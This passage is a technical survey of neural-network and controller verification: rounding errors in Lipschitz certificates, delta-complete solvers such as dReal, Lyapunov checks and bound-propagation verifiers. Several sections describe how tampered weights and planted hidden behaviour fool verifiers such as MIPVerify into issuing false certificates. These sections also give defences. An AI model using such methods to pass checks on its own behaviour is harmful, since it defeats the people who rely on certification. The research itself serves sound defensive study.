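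The first search looked for any false certificate. It started from a test image, moved to a point where the network's answer changes, and looked for two nearby inputs with different answers, one of which the certifier had certified as robust at that distance. It stopped after finding 30 such pairs for each network. The radii ranged from about 4 × 10^−8 to 2 × 10^−6. In half precision, which keeps only 11 binary digits, they reached about 0.009, and in double precision they were at most 5 × 10^−15. Murray confirmed every pair in exact arithmetic. So a certifier can still issue false certificates about a network that rounds, even if its code is formally verified, it uses an upper bound for L, and it does no rounding of its own.

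Protection against changes of 10^−7 has no practical use, so the second search used the standard radii of 0.3, 0.25 and 0.141. It started from ordinary test images and considered only changes that an ordinary image file can store. It found no false certificates on the three naturally trained networks. A good explanation is that rounding errors in these networks are tiny and most images pass the check by a wide margin, although the certifier itself never checks that the errors are tiny.

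In the third experiment, Murray tampered with the networks' weights. The tampered MNIST network's test accuracy was 98.33 percent, down from 98.40 percent, and the certifier issued 9,549 certificates at distance 0.3. The search refuted 24 of them. On the tampered Fashion MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks, it refuted 204 and 370 certificates, or 2.5 and 7.9 percent of those issued. More may be false, because the search was incomplete. The certifier could not distinguish the tampered networks from the originals, because L was the same and the margins were nearly so. Someone who downloads a network from a stranger therefore can't rely on these certificates, even if the certifier is formally verified.

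### A check that allows for rounding

A larger L does not solve the problem, because rounding makes the output jump by an amount that doesn't shrink as two inputs get closer. For example, when 1 + x is computed in single precision at x = 2^−24, the result rounds down to 1. At the next larger single-precision number, only 2^−47 away, it rounds up to 1 + 2^−23. The output changes almost 17 million times as much as the input, although the exact function has slope 1. Goodfellow remarked in 2018 that, on a digital computer, a function is either constant or not Lipschitz.

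Murray instead keeps the L of the exact network and allows for rounding separately. Let m be the margin that the running network gives at x, and let x′ be any input within ε. The exact margin at x is at least m − E₁, where E₁ bounds the effect of rounding at x. Moving to x′ lowers the exact margin by at most L·ε. Rounding at x′ can then lower it by at most E₂, a bound that has to hold for every input within ε. The network's answer is therefore safe if

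m − L·ε − E₁ − E₂ > 0.

If the margin is 0.7, L = 2 and ε = 0.3, the exact check passes with 0.1 to spare. The repaired check passes only if E₁ + E₂ is less than 0.1.

The certifier computes E₁ and E₂ layer by layer. Each layer magnifies the error it receives by at most roughly its spectral norm, and adds new error in proportion to the size of the numbers it handles. The new error also depends on how many products the layer adds up. For 3,072 products in single precision, it is at most about 0.0002 of the sum of their sizes. In half precision the corresponding bound is larger than that sum, so the certifier can't certify anything on any of the networks. These error rules fail if a number becomes too large for the format, so the certifier first proves at each layer that this can't happen.

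E₁ and E₂ are worst-case bounds, and the actual errors are usually much smaller. Before deployment, a developer can also run the network in double precision and measure how far the single-precision values differ from it. Adding the small error bound for double precision to this measurement gives a tighter bound that is still proven. Murray extended the tests to networks for handwritten characters (EMNIST) and particle collisions (HIGGS), and measured the percentage of test inputs that each check certified:

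| Network | Exact arithmetic assumed | Rounding allowed for | With measurement |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 95.74 | 95.50 | 95.65 |
| Fashion MNIST | 83.65 | 82.16 | 82.98 |
| CIFAR-10 | 46.12 | 18.90 | 32.95 |
| EMNIST, 62 classes | 86.17 | 85.01 | 85.66 |
| EMNIST, 47 classes | 77.75 | 74.06 | 76.24 |
| HIGGS | 82.88 | 76.76 | 81.62 |

Few certificates are lost except on CIFAR-10, where more than half disappear and measurement restores about half of those. Rounding errors grow with the length of the input, and they are large compared with L·ε on CIFAR-10 because the vector length of an input there is about 207 times ε, compared with about 35 times ε on EMNIST. Network size doesn't explain the loss, since the EMNIST network with 62 classes has the same hidden layers and loses only about one point.

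L is also loose on CIFAR-10 before any allowance for rounding. Attacks changed the network's answer on 33 percent of the test images and the exact check certified 46 percent, which leaves about a fifth undecided.

The repaired check rejected every false certificate the searches had found. It certified nothing on the tampered networks at the standard radii, which is safe but leaves their owner without certificates.

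It is also much faster than the Dafny program. Murray runs Gram iteration in double precision and tracks its rounding error, so the result is still an upper bound. Computing the spectral norms for CIFAR-10 took 19.5 seconds instead of many hours. Each certificate then took 2 to 16 milliseconds on a laptop, depending on the network and on whether the check used measurements. Murray knew of only one other public verifier that accounts for rounding error on networks of this size, ERAN, which took 92 to 547 milliseconds on a graphics card.

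### What the Rocq proof leaves unverified

Murray proved the theory in the proof assistant Rocq, including the repaired check and the new version of Gram iteration. The proof assumes that the spectral norm exists and has nine textbook properties, and it uses up to six axioms from Rocq's standard library. None of these assumptions is controversial.

A bigger gap is that no formal proof connects the theorems to the certifier, the roughly 2,000-line Python program that produced the results above. Murray checked that the certifier's exact-arithmetic part reproduces the Dafny program's outputs on the three image networks, and audited the parts that deal with rounding. Generative AI helped write both the Rocq proof and the Python code. This is a minor concern for the proof, because Rocq checks every step and Murray audited the definitions, axioms and main statements, but the Python code is backed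 only by tests and a human audit.

The Dafny program is verified, but its guarantee is about an idealised network without rounding. Murray's theorem is about a network that rounds, but a user has to trust unverified code to apply it, because producing a verified program from the Rocq proof remains future work.

The theorem also assumes that every operation rounds to the nearest representable number and that extremely small results keep some of their digits. Murray found that TensorFlow, a widely used machine learning library, replaces such results with zero in single and double precision. An extension of the theory covers this case, but only on paper. The theory does not yet cover hardware that combines several operations before rounding, or accelerators that compute in reduced precision.

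## Delta-complete solvers: which of their two answers is a proof

A Lipschitz certificate depends on a proven constant L for the function. Delta-complete solvers are more general. The user supplies a formula, which may contain exponentials, sines and solutions of differential equations, and the solver searches a bounded region for values that satisfy it. To check a safety property, the user asks for a counterexample, an x in D with f(x) at most 0. If none exists, f is positive on all of D.

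No program can answer such questions correctly in every case once formulas may contain the sine function. Part of the difficulty is that, however many digits of f(x) a computer calculates, if they are all 0 it can't determine whether the value is exactly 0 or only very small. Gao, Avigad and Clarke (2012), in *δ-Complete Decision Procedures for Satisfiability over the Reals*, avoided this problem by asking a slightly looser question.

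### The two answers

Choose a small positive number δ (delta). The delta-weakening of a formula relaxes each comparison by δ, so f(x) = 0 becomes |f(x)| ≤ δ, and f(x) ≤ 0 becomes f(x) ≤ δ. A delta-complete solver always stops with one of two answers, and the answer it gives is always correct:

- "unsat", short for unsatisfiable, means that the original formula has no solution.
- "delta-sat" means that the weakened formula has a solution.

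Only "unsat" proves the safety property. This answer applies to the original formula, so f is positive throughout D however large δ was. "Delta-sat" means only that f(x) is at most δ somewhere in D, which can be true whether or not the property holds.

Suppose a solver is asked whether f(x) = x² − x + 0.26 is 0 or less anywhere on [0, 1], where its minimum is 0.01. With δ = 0.1, the solver may answer "unsat", because f is always above 0, or "delta-sat", because f(0.5) is below 0.1. A companion paper, *δ-Decidability over the Reals* (Gao, Avigad and Clarke, 2012), calls this overlap the "grey area". With δ = 0.001, the solver must answer "unsat", because f never gets that low.

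The solver must answer "delta-sat" for g, which has the notch, at every δ, so it can never falsely certify g as safe. But it may also answer "delta-sat" for f when δ = 0.1, so this answer does not distinguish a safe function from an unsafe one. Solvers usually return a point with the answer, but the point need not be a counterexample. For g with δ = 0.1, it could be x = 0.4, where g is 0.02. With δ = 0.001, the point must lie within about 0.000275 of the notch's centre, but even then it may not be a counterexample, because g is negative only within 0.00025 of the centre. Evaluating g at the point with interval arithmetic will usually show whether it is one.

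A delta-complete solver is a sound verifier if we treat "unsat" as proof that the property holds and "delta-sat" as unknown. After "delta-sat", the user can try again with a smaller δ. If a continuous function f is positive on a closed, bounded region, it has a positive minimum there, so a small enough δ will force "unsat". With enough computing time, the user can therefore prove any true safety property of this kind. But there is no general method for finding in advance how small δ has to be, and if the minimum of f is exactly 0, the solver will answer "delta-sat" for every δ.

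### A sampled check that covers every point

Gao and colleagues prove that a delta-complete procedure exists by describing one. It needs a modulus of continuity, which is a rule for how close two inputs must be to keep their outputs within a given tolerance. If f has Lipschitz constant L, the rule is to divide the tolerance by L. For the question "is there an x in D with f(x) ≤ 0?", the procedure amounts to this:

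1. Find a distance r such that f changes by less than δ/4 between any two points within r of each other.
2. Choose finitely many points so that every x in D is within r of one of them.
3. Compute f at each chosen point with an error below δ/8.
4. Answer "delta-sat" if any computed value is below δ/2, and "unsat" otherwise.

If a computed value is below δ/2, the true value there is below δ/2 + δ/8 = 5δ/8, which is less than δ, so "delta-sat" is correct. If every computed value is at least δ/2, the true value at every chosen point is at least 3δ/8. Any other x lies within r of a chosen point, so f(x) is at least 3δ/8 − δ/4 = δ/8, which is positive, and "unsat" is correct.

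For f with δ = 0.1, the procedure needs to test only 26 points, spaced 0.04 apart. The value at 0.48 is 0.0104, well below δ/2, so the procedure returns "delta-sat". With δ = 0.001, it can use 2,501 points spaced 0.0004 apart. Every value is at least 0.01, well above δ/2, so it returns "unsat".

This is the covering argument behind Lipschitz certificates, with an allowance for errors in evaluating f, so it has the same weakness. If the procedure uses the slope of 0.99 estimated from samples instead of the true constant of 41, it can return a false "unsat" for g.

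Gao and colleagues show that the problem is NP-complete for formulas with exponentials and sines, so although the procedure always stops, it may take impractically long.

### Interval constraint propagation

In practice, solvers use interval constraint propagation, which discards boxes that cannot contain a solution. Gao and colleagues give the example x − y² = 0, with x in [1, 2] and y in [0, 4]. If y is in [2, 4], then y² is in [4, 16], and interval arithmetic puts x − y² in [−15, −2]. This interval does not contain 0, so the solver can cut the range of y to [0, 2] without losing a solution. It can then cut the range to [0, 1.5], since y in [1.5, 2] puts x − y² in [−3, −0.25]. When a formula has several constraints, using one to narrow a variable often lets the solver use another to narrow a different variable.

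The solver prunes a box in this way until nothing changes. If the box is now empty, the solver moves on to the next one. If the box is not empty but is smaller than a preset size, the solver stops and returns "delta-sat". Otherwise, it splits the box in two and continues with both halves. When no boxes remain, it returns "unsat".

The algorithm is delta-complete, for a small enough preset size, if and only if pruning meets three conditions. Gao and colleagues show what goes wrong without each of them:

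- Pruning must never enlarge a box. Otherwise the program might run forever.
- If any of the box is left, interval arithmetic must not rule out a solution there. Otherwise "delta-sat" can be wrong. For x² + 1 = 0 on [−1, 1], a faulty rule might prune the box to the single point 1 and report a solution, although the left side is 2 there.
- Pruning must never remove a solution. Otherwise "unsat" can be wrong, as it would be for a rule that empties every box.

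Relying only on "unsat" requires just the last condition and a guarantee that splitting a box leaves no gap between the halves. An "unsat" answer is then an interval proof like the one that certified f with 37 boxes. The conditions also cover rounding, because the boxes have floating-point endpoints and the computed intervals must contain every true value.

The theorem is less secure for "delta-sat" than for "unsat". For "delta-sat" only, its proof assumes that intervals computed on tiny boxes are not much wider than the true range, which the definitions do not require. A later version of the algorithm removes the need for this assumption by splitting boxes until the computed interval is narrower than δ.

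### How far to trust "unsat"

A program can depart from the algorithm described above. Gao, Kong and Clarke (2014), in *Proof Generation from Delta-Decisions*, report a fault they found while building dReal, the best-known delta-complete solver. The standard C library that came with Ubuntu 12.10 made serious errors in exponential and trigonometric functions. With upward rounding, which interval arithmetic needs, it gave the sine of −2.437592 as more than 10^53, when the true value is about −0.65. Errors like this can make a solver discard a box that contains a solution, and the fault affected every constraint solver that used the library.

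To fix this, they made dReal produce a proof that another program could check. The proof records how the solver eliminated every box, using two rules of logic and two kinds of basic fact. One kind is that two smaller boxes together cover a larger one, and the other is that a constraint fails throughout some small box. For example, y = x² is impossible when x is in [1.7, 2] and y is in [1, 2], because y − x² then lies in [−3, −0.89].

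The checker confirms each basic fact with simple, reliable interval arithmetic. This check doesn't depend on how the solver found the boxes, so a bug in the search can prevent a proof but cannot cause the checker to accept a false one. If the checker can't confirm a fact directly, it splits the box and sends both halves back to the solver for a more detailed proof.

Gao and colleagues tried this on 916 nonlinear inequalities from Flyspeck, the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture. With δ = 0.001 and five minutes per inequality, dReal returned "unsat" for 107. They generated and validated proofs for 72 of these but could not do so for the rest, which they put at about 30.

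Checking a proof could take much longer than solving the problem. dReal solved one polynomial inequality in six variables in 1.74 seconds, but the proof had more than two million lines and took 204 seconds to check. Short proofs could also be slow to check. For another inequality, dReal finished in a hundredth of a second and produced an 11-line proof, but the checker broke it into 8,191 subproblems and had not finished after five minutes.

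Nothing suggests that any of the unvalidated answers was wrong, but accepting them means trusting dReal and its libraries rather than the much simpler program that checked the other 72. That checker had not been formally proved correct either, and Gao and colleagues left implementing it in a proof assistant to future work.

### Whether "delta-sat" is a warning

In their 2012 paper on decision procedures, Gao and colleagues defend the looseness of "delta-sat" by arguing that if a system would become unsafe under a tiny perturbation, "it can hardly be regarded as safe in practice". An engineer can set δ to the error the system should tolerate, and "delta-sat" then means that the system is either unsafe or too fragile.

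This is a good reason to withhold a certificate only if δ matches some real disturbance. The solver adds δ to the terms of a formula, and their scale can be arbitrary. If the minimum of f(x) is 0.01, then the minimum of 100·f(x) is 1, but requiring either one to be positive is the same safety property. With δ = 0.1, the solver could answer "delta-sat" for f(x) but must answer "unsat" for 100·f(x), even though the system is no more robust.

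The argument also doesn't apply to mathematics, as Gao and colleagues accept. An inequality that holds by a tiny margin is still true, and no engineering tolerance is involved. For theorem proving, they recommend reducing δ until the solver returns "unsat".

### Lyapunov functions

An important use of delta-complete solvers is checking controllers. Suppose a controller is meant to bring a machine to rest at an equilibrium, which we place at x = 0. The machine's motion, including the controller's actions, follows x′ = F(x). A Lyapunov function V resembles an energy. It is 0 at the equilibrium, and at every other state in the region D, V is positive and its rate of change along the motion, V̇, is negative.

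If such a V exists, the machine approaches the equilibrium from every starting state in some region around it. One such region is the set of states where V is at most some number c, provided this set is closed and bounded and lies inside D. A trajectory that starts in the set can never leave, because V would have to rise, and since V keeps falling, the state tends to 0. Each such V therefore proves that this set lies within the region of attraction, which is the set of all starting states that lead to the equilibrium.

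In *Neural Lyapunov Control*, Chang, Roohi and Gao (2020) trained a controller and a neural network for V together. Their learner adjusts both on sampled states, and dReal then searches for a state where V ≤ 0 or V̇ ≥ 0. If dReal answers "delta-sat", the state it returns is added to the training data and training continues. Some of these states are not real counterexamples, but this does no harm because they are used only as extra training data. The loop ends when dReal answers "unsat". According to *Survey on safe robot control via learning* (2025), the certified regions were in some cases 600 percent larger than those for a common kind of linear controller.

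Bechihi and Kapnopoulos (2025), in *Region of Attraction Estimate Learning and Verification for Nonlinear Systems*, give an example that is small enough to follow in detail. The system is a Van der Pol oscillator run backwards in time:

x₁′ = −x₂

x₂′ = x₁ + (x₁² − 1)x₂

The candidate V is the sum of (φ(x) − φ(0))², where φ is a network with 512 hidden units, and a quadratic term that is positive everywhere except at 0. This construction makes V positive everywhere except at 0, so the solver only has to check that V decreases along the system's trajectories.

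Bechihi and Kapnopoulos trained φ on a grid of 50 by 50 states, with each coordinate running from −3 to 3. To cover the states in between, they centred a square on each point that had passed, with sides equal to the grid step, about 0.12. In each square they used dReal to search for a state at least 0.0001 from the equilibrium with V̇ ≥ 0, setting δ to a millionth of the grid step. An "unsat" answer proves that V falls throughout the square, except perhaps within 0.0001 of the equilibrium. After any other answer, they removed that grid point and every point where V was higher. A spurious counterexample could therefore shrink the certified region but not make the certificate false.

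### The neighbourhood of the equilibrium

The solver has to leave out a small neighbourhood of the equilibrium because V and V̇ are both exactly 0 there. For example, the system x′ = −x is stable, and with V = x² we get V̇ = −2x², which is negative everywhere except at 0. But with δ = 0.001 the weakened condition is that V̇ is at least −0.001, and every x within about 0.022 of 0 satisfies it. Reducing δ shrinks this interval but never removes it, so the solver can answer "delta-sat" for every δ even though the system is stable. If we exclude the states within 0.1 of the equilibrium, V̇ is at most −0.02 on the rest, and the solver must answer "unsat" when δ is 0.001.

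The resulting proof is weaker than a proof of asymptotic stability, which requires the state to stay near the equilibrium and converge to it. It shows that trajectories from the certified region reach the excluded neighbourhood. They may leave again, but V can't then rise above the highest value it takes in that neighbourhood, so they stay close to the equilibrium, though they might circle it forever. This property is called practical stability. Chang and colleagues consider disturbances within the excluded ball physically insignificant. That is reasonable for a drone that hovers very close to its target, but the certificate should still state that it proves only practical stability.

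In *Formal Synthesis of Lyapunov Neural Networks*, Abate, Ahmed and colleagues avoid the exclusion by using only polynomials. Their networks square each hidden value instead of applying a ReLU, and the systems have polynomial equations, so V and V̇ are polynomials. Z3, a solver that handles polynomials exactly, can then check every state except 0 without a δ. An "unsat" answer proves asymptotic stability, and any counterexample is genuine. For one two-dimensional system, a network with two hidden units passed the check on a disc of radius 100 at the third attempt.

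Z3's exact method handles a narrower range of systems and networks than delta-complete solvers do. It does not cover sines or the common tanh activation, and it quickly becomes slow on larger problems. When Abate and colleagues tried networks with two hidden layers on discs of radius 200 and 500, every run timed out.

Bechihi and Kapnopoulos keep dReal and deal with the neighbourhood by hand. Close to the equilibrium the motion is almost linear, and they choose the quadratic part of V so that

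V̇ = −α|x|² + ρ(x),

where α is positive and ρ(x) shrinks faster than |x|² as x approaches 0. Bounds on the dynamics and on the network's weights give a radius within which ρ is too small to make V̇ positive. The formula covers the inside of that radius and dReal covers the outside, so together they prove asymptotic stability. This works only if the formula's radius is at least as large as the one dReal leaves out. Bechihi and Kapnopoulos used 0.0001 in their experiments but do not report what the formula gives for the trained networks, so a reader would have to calculate it to check that the two parts meet.

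Hu, Liu and Wang (2026), in *Learning Neural Controllers for Nonlinear Systems from Data*, also divide the region, for systems whose equations they first identify from measurements. They use an interval-based solver on the outer part. Inside the excluded ball, they approximate the system by a linear one and apply semidefinite programming, a type of numerical optimisation. These optimisers normally round their calculations, and Abate and colleagues call methods that rely on them numerically unsound. Unless someone checks the optimiser's result exactly, the inner part of the proof is weaker than the outer part.

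### Faster verifiers and looser arithmetic

dReal is too slow for many of these problems, and researchers have begun to replace it with the network verifier α,β-CROWN. Li, Zhong and colleagues, in *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling*, extended α,β-CROWN to handle V̇ and timed both programs:

| System | dReal | α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|
| Van der Pol | 39,265 s | 3.94 s |
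| Double integrator | 359 s | 3.00 s |
| Path tracking, one version | 114 s | 3.77 s |
| Cart and pole | did not finish | 76,443 s |

The cart and pole, in which a moving cart balances a pole, still took 21 hours. For a flying robot with more variables, α,β-CROWN needed 29 hours to prove only that the system never leaves a certain set. All of these checks exclude an inner set around the equilibrium. Li and colleagues choose an inner set where V is at most some small number and prove that trajectories enter it and stay there.

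Much of the speed comes from a better kind of bound. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) explains that the program works backwards through a formula to find a linear function that lies below it on the whole box. The minimum of a linear function on a box is easy to find. If that minimum is not positive, the program splits the box. A graphics card can process tens of thousands of boxes at once.

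Linear bounds also preserve the dependence of several terms on the same input, so those terms can cancel. When we wrote the notch in g as three ReLU units, interval arithmetic gave [−80h, 80h] for their sum on a box of width h to the right of the notch. The linear bounds there are 40(x − 0.5029), −80(x − 0.5034) and 40(x − 0.5039), which add up to exactly 0.

The terms in the sum cancel exactly only in exact arithmetic. In single precision, rounding can leave an error of a few millionths in either direction. If the error is upward, the supposed lower bound lies above the function. dReal's intervals allow for such errors, provided its libraries work correctly. The algorithm in the tutorial by Li and colleagues multiplies and adds coefficients without rounding lower bounds down, and its soundness theorem treats those calculations as exact.

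An error of a few millionths would not matter for f, whose minimum is 0.01. For a Lyapunov function, the margin shrinks to zero near the equilibrium, so the size of the region excluded around the equilibrium determines whether rounding can change the answer.

The tutorial's introductory example also contains a deliberate tolerance. For a system that moves in steps, the program has to prove that V after a step is less than 0.9 times V before it, plus 10^−6. The tolerance makes the certificate easier to obtain by weakening what it proves, whereas δ in dReal never affects what "unsat" proves. V must still fall whenever it is at least 10^−5, but it may rise when it is smaller.

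## Rounding in the verifier and in the deployed network

α,β-CROWN and most of its competitors certify properties of an idealised network that computes with exact real numbers, but they do their own calculations in ordinary floating-point arithmetic. Rounding can therefore produce a false certificate in two separate ways. The verifier's rounding may give it a wrong bound, so that the property fails even for the ideal network. Or the bound may be correct for the ideal network, while the deployed network, which also rounds, breaks the property.

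### How the main verifiers work

Most current verifiers use bound propagation. They start from the ranges of the inputs and compute bounds for one layer after another, either as plain intervals or as linear functions. The linear functions have to deal with the bend in the ReLU. Suppose the input z of one unit can be anywhere from −1 to 3. Over that range

αz ≤ max(0, z) ≤ 0.75(z + 1)

for every α between 0 and 1, so the verifier can replace the ReLU with these two lines. α-CROWN, one of the methods inside α,β-CROWN, adjusts α for each unit to get the best final bound. A bad choice of α only makes the bound looser, so in exact arithmetic this search needs no guarantee of its own.

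If the final bound is not positive, the verifier branches. It can split on the sign of z instead of cutting D into smaller regions. The unit outputs 0 in the branch with z ≤ 0 and z in the branch with z ≥ 0, so neither branch needs the two lines. Each further unit it splits can double the number of branches.

Mixed-integer programming leaves the branching to a general-purpose optimiser. For the same unit, the verifier introduces a variable d that must be 0 or 1, and describes the output a by four conditions:

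a ≥ 0, a ≥ z, a ≤ 3d and a ≤ z + 1 − d.

When d = 0, these conditions force a to be 0, and when d = 1, they force a to equal z. The optimiser then searches for the smallest value of f that all the conditions allow. In the tool descriptions that Ladner and colleagues collected for the 2026 competition, six of the thirteen entrants, including the winner and the runner-up, list the commercial optimiser Gurobi as required or optional.

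These optimisers compute in double precision and tolerate small errors, typically about 10^−6. If they accept a point that slightly breaks a condition, the worst result is a false alarm. Errors in their lower bounds are more dangerous, because an optimiser discards a branch when its lower bound on f there is positive. It stops looking for lower values once its estimate of the possible gain falls below the tolerance. If this leaves the bound slightly too high, the optimiser can discard a branch that contains a real counterexample.

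### Two early demonstrations

MIPVerify is a mixed-integer verifier that in theory answers every question with yes or no. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, tested it on small networks for handwritten digits and colour pictures. They took 32 test images of each kind and dimmed each one until MIPVerify could only just certify it. They then searched the certified region for an image that would get a different label when the network ran in PyTorch, a widely used machine learning library. They tried five of the ways PyTorch can compute the same layer, and found such an image in 82 of the 320 combinations of starting image and method.

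Winograd convolution, a fast method with larger rounding errors, contradicted the certificate in 32 of 64 cases, while plain matrix multiplication on the same graphics card did so in only 8. This suggests that much of the problem came from how PyTorch ran the network, not only from MIPVerify.

CROWN, an early bound-propagation method, certified 29 of the 32 original digit images but none of the dimmed ones, because its bounds were too loose for such close cases. But loose bounds do not reliably prevent false certificates, since Jia and Rinard also designed a network for which CROWN issued one.

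In *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier* (2021), Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues produced a much larger error from the verifier's rounding. They added hidden behaviour to a digit classifier so that a small change to any image could change the answer. The verifier, MIPVerify, missed this because its optimiser rounded away a small number added to very large ones, just as single precision computes 2^24 + 1 − 2^24 as 0. MIPVerify reported that 4.38 percent of test images were misclassified or vulnerable, the same as for the original classifier, when the true figure was 100 percent. Gurobi and two other optimisers gave wrong answers on a smaller network of the same design.

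Zombori and colleagues also found a simple defence. They changed every weight at random by at most one part in a billion, which had no effect on accuracy. In about half of the cases, this permanently disabled the hidden behaviour. In the rest, MIPVerify detected the behaviour on 98.3 percent of the test images. The defence works against networks that depend on two huge numbers cancelling exactly, but it does not make the optimiser's bounds sound.

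### Wrong answers from current tools

Few developers have changed their verifiers' arithmetic since then. Of the thirteen entrants in 2026, only PyRAT, which came third, is described as sound under floating-point arithmetic, and only when it runs on a CPU. On a GPU, it relies on PyTorch, which gives no control over the direction of rounding.

In *Towards Continuous Constraint Programming for Sound Neural Network Verification*, Tsao and Talbot tested four established verifiers on nine problems from a set with known answers. Such tools normally begin with an attack, a quick search for a counterexample, but Tsao and Talbot switched the attacks off so that the tools had to rely on their bounds. α,β-CROWN on a CPU and PyRAT on a GPU both issued false certificates on two small problems that do have counterexamples.

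In the 2025 competition, α,β-CROWN used attacks and a mixed-integer optimiser and made no mistakes on the full set of 100 problems. If an attack finds the counterexample, the tool does not need to compute a bound, so it can have a good competition record even if its method for computing bounds is unsound. However, nine problems are too few to estimate an error rate, and the experiment does not separate rounding errors from ordinary programming errors.

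The sound alternatives were slow. With outward rounding, PyRAT solved only one of the nine problems in the five minutes allowed, because it had to keep switching the processor's rounding direction. JET, an interval solver that Tsao and Talbot wrote for graphics cards, solved two, both correctly. Tsao and Talbot also show that Gurobi's solution to a set of equations lies outside intervals guaranteed to contain a true solution. This confirms that Gurobi gives no guarantee, but the solution misses the intervals by only a few parts in 10^14, so the result doesn't show that Gurobi's errors are large enough to matter.

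The competition now includes problems designed to catch unsound tools. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) describes a set inspired by the planted failures of Zhou and colleagues. Every problem in the set has a counterexample, so a tool that certifies one probably has a bug. Announcing this lets a tool avoid penalties by never certifying anything in that set. Many other sets are unlikely to expose a false certificate. One set for vision transformers excludes problems for which an attack found a counterexample, and its designers warn that the remaining ones may not reveal soundness issues.

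Planted failures test the whole program, and rounding is only one thing that can go wrong. Zhou and colleagues, for example, found a bug in a library. Agate, which came last in 2026, lost points partly because a last-minute bug corrupted its counterexamples. Such bugs may become harder for people to spot as AI writes more of the code. Researchers at Stony Brook University created the runner-up, vibecheck, in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code.

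Rounding also complicates the judging. Earlier competitions accepted a counterexample if it satisfied the conditions to within a small tolerance. If the minimum of f over D is 0.00005 and the tolerance is 0.0001, one tool could prove that f is positive, another could return the minimizer as a counterexample, and the judges could count both answers as correct.

In 2026 the organisers ran every counterexample through one fixed version of ONNX Runtime. A counterexample now refutes a certificate only if the input lies exactly in D and the computed output breaks the property with no tolerance. If the output falls short of breaking the property by at most 0.0001, the tool still gets its points, but the certificate is not refuted. Ladner and colleagues call this a compromise, because ONNX Runtime rounds too. A correct proof about the exact network could still count as wrong if ONNX Runtime rounded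 a tiny positive f down to zero.

### Checking 208,020 certificates again

Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts*, tested how often rounding invalidates an ordinary certificate, using networks that classify film reviews as positive or negative. The networks read a text word by word and keep a list of numbers as memory. At each word, the network replaces each number h in the list with a·h + u, where a is a forgetting factor between 0 and 1 and u depends on the latest words. Most of the certificates state that replacing words with synonyms cannot change the classification. Some also cover any number of copies of a passage placed before the review.

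Xie and Alanwar first computed the certificates with double-precision intervals, without outward rounding. They then wrote a second program that repeats each step and widens the result. After a basic operation such as a multiplication, it moves each end of the interval outward to the next representable number. After an exponential or a square root, it moves each end outward by four representable numbers. For sums, it widens the interval by an error bound that holds in whatever order the library adds the terms.

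All 208,020 certificates from 39 trained networks survived. Widening lowered bounds near zero, where a small change matters most, by at most 2.5 × 10^−11. An earlier run on other networks also lost no certificates, and it gained one because the second program could use an additional argument. In that run, one validity check failed on a single review, and Xie and Alanwar amended the criteria afterwards. The larger run needed no amendment.

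This is good evidence that rounding rarely matters when double-precision intervals certify small, naturally trained networks. It is weaker evidence about verification in general, because the networks have only two layers and most of the certificates concern the same 1,000 reviews under different conditions. Xie and Alanwar also did not re-check their results from shapes more elaborate than boxes, or from auto_LiRPA, the library on which α,β-CROWN is built. When they shrank the region to a single input, 23 of the lower bounds from one mode of auto_LiRPA exceeded the value they were supposed to bound.

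The interval certificates for two older designs, the GRU and the LSTM, were also left out because every one would have failed under outward rounding. In these networks, the tiny allowances for rounding error grow at each step over about 1,460 words, until the intervals are too wide to be useful. The certificates may well be true even though this method cannot prove them.

Xie and Alanwar tested the second program extensively but did not prove it correct. It assumes that library functions such as the exponential are wrong by at most two units in the last binary digit. They tested each function on ten million random inputs and some harder ones, and the largest error they measured was one unit. They also found that the square root on their machines was not always correctly rounded, although the IEEE standard requires it to be.

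All of these certificates apply to exact networks, and Xie and Alanwar point out that a single-precision version is a different network. In one of their models, 11 percent of the forgetting factors in the first layer round to exactly 1. At those positions, part of the memory does not fade at all, though it would fade slowly in the exact network.

### When the deployed network computes something else

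Szász and colleagues distinguish theoretical soundness, which concerns only the exact values of f, from practical soundness, which also depends on where the network may run. Let an environment e specify the number format, the hardware and the order of operations, and let f_e(x) be the value that the program computes there. A verifier is practically sound if, whenever it certifies a property, f_e(x) is positive for every x in D and every permitted environment e. In some environments, f_e(x) can vary randomly between runs because parallel processors may add numbers in whatever order they become available.

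A verifier can be sound for the network in exact arithmetic without being sound for the deployed floating-point program, and vice versa. Suppose a network's output is 2^24 + 1 − 2^24. The exact result is 1, but a single-precision program that works from left to right gets 0. The property "the output is above 0.5" therefore holds only for the exact network, and "the output is below 0.5" holds only for the program.

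Rounding can make a sum depend on the order in which the numbers are added, although every order gives the same total in exact arithmetic. A single unit may add thousands of products, which a parallel processor divides into groups before adding up the partial sums. Even ten numbers can be added in 34,459,425 ways, counting a + b and b + a as the same.

A verifier that uses outward rounding can still miss the deployed program's output if it performs the operations in a different order from the program. If it first computes 2^24 − 2^24, which is exactly 0, and then adds 1, it gets the interval [1, 1]. Neither step needs rounding, so the interval is never widened. It contains the exact value but not the 0 that the deployed program returns. Double precision and exact fractions also give 1, so making the verifier more accurate does not help, because the deployed program does not compute the exact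 function.

If the verifier used the same order and format as the program, its interval would be [0, 2], which does contain 0. Ordinary rounding gives a result between the rounded-down and rounded-up ones, so outward rounding covers any program that performs the same operations in the same order. But verifiers often get tight bounds by rearranging the network's formulas in ways that are valid for exact numbers but not for rounded ones. α,β-CROWN cancels terms, as it does for the three ReLU units of the notch in g, and Jia and Rinard note that verifiers typically merge layers when a ReLU is always active.

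Szász and colleagues tested several well-known verifiers and found that specially designed networks could make each of them give wrong results about how those networks behave when deployed.

In principle, the difference between the exact network and the program can be arbitrarily large. Without activation functions, an exact network is a linear function, but rounding makes it nonlinear in floating-point arithmetic. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025) prove in *Floating-Point Neural Networks Are Provably Robust Universal Approximators* that floating-point networks without activation functions can compute the correctly rounded value of any function on inputs between −1 and 1.

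Ordinary training is unlikely to produce such a network, and Murray's search found no false certificates on naturally trained networks at the usual radii. The main risk is a supplier who wants a bad network to pass. Zombori and colleagues were concerned about this because they expected official bodies to begin certifying AI systems, perhaps using verifiers.

### Making a certificate cover the deployed network

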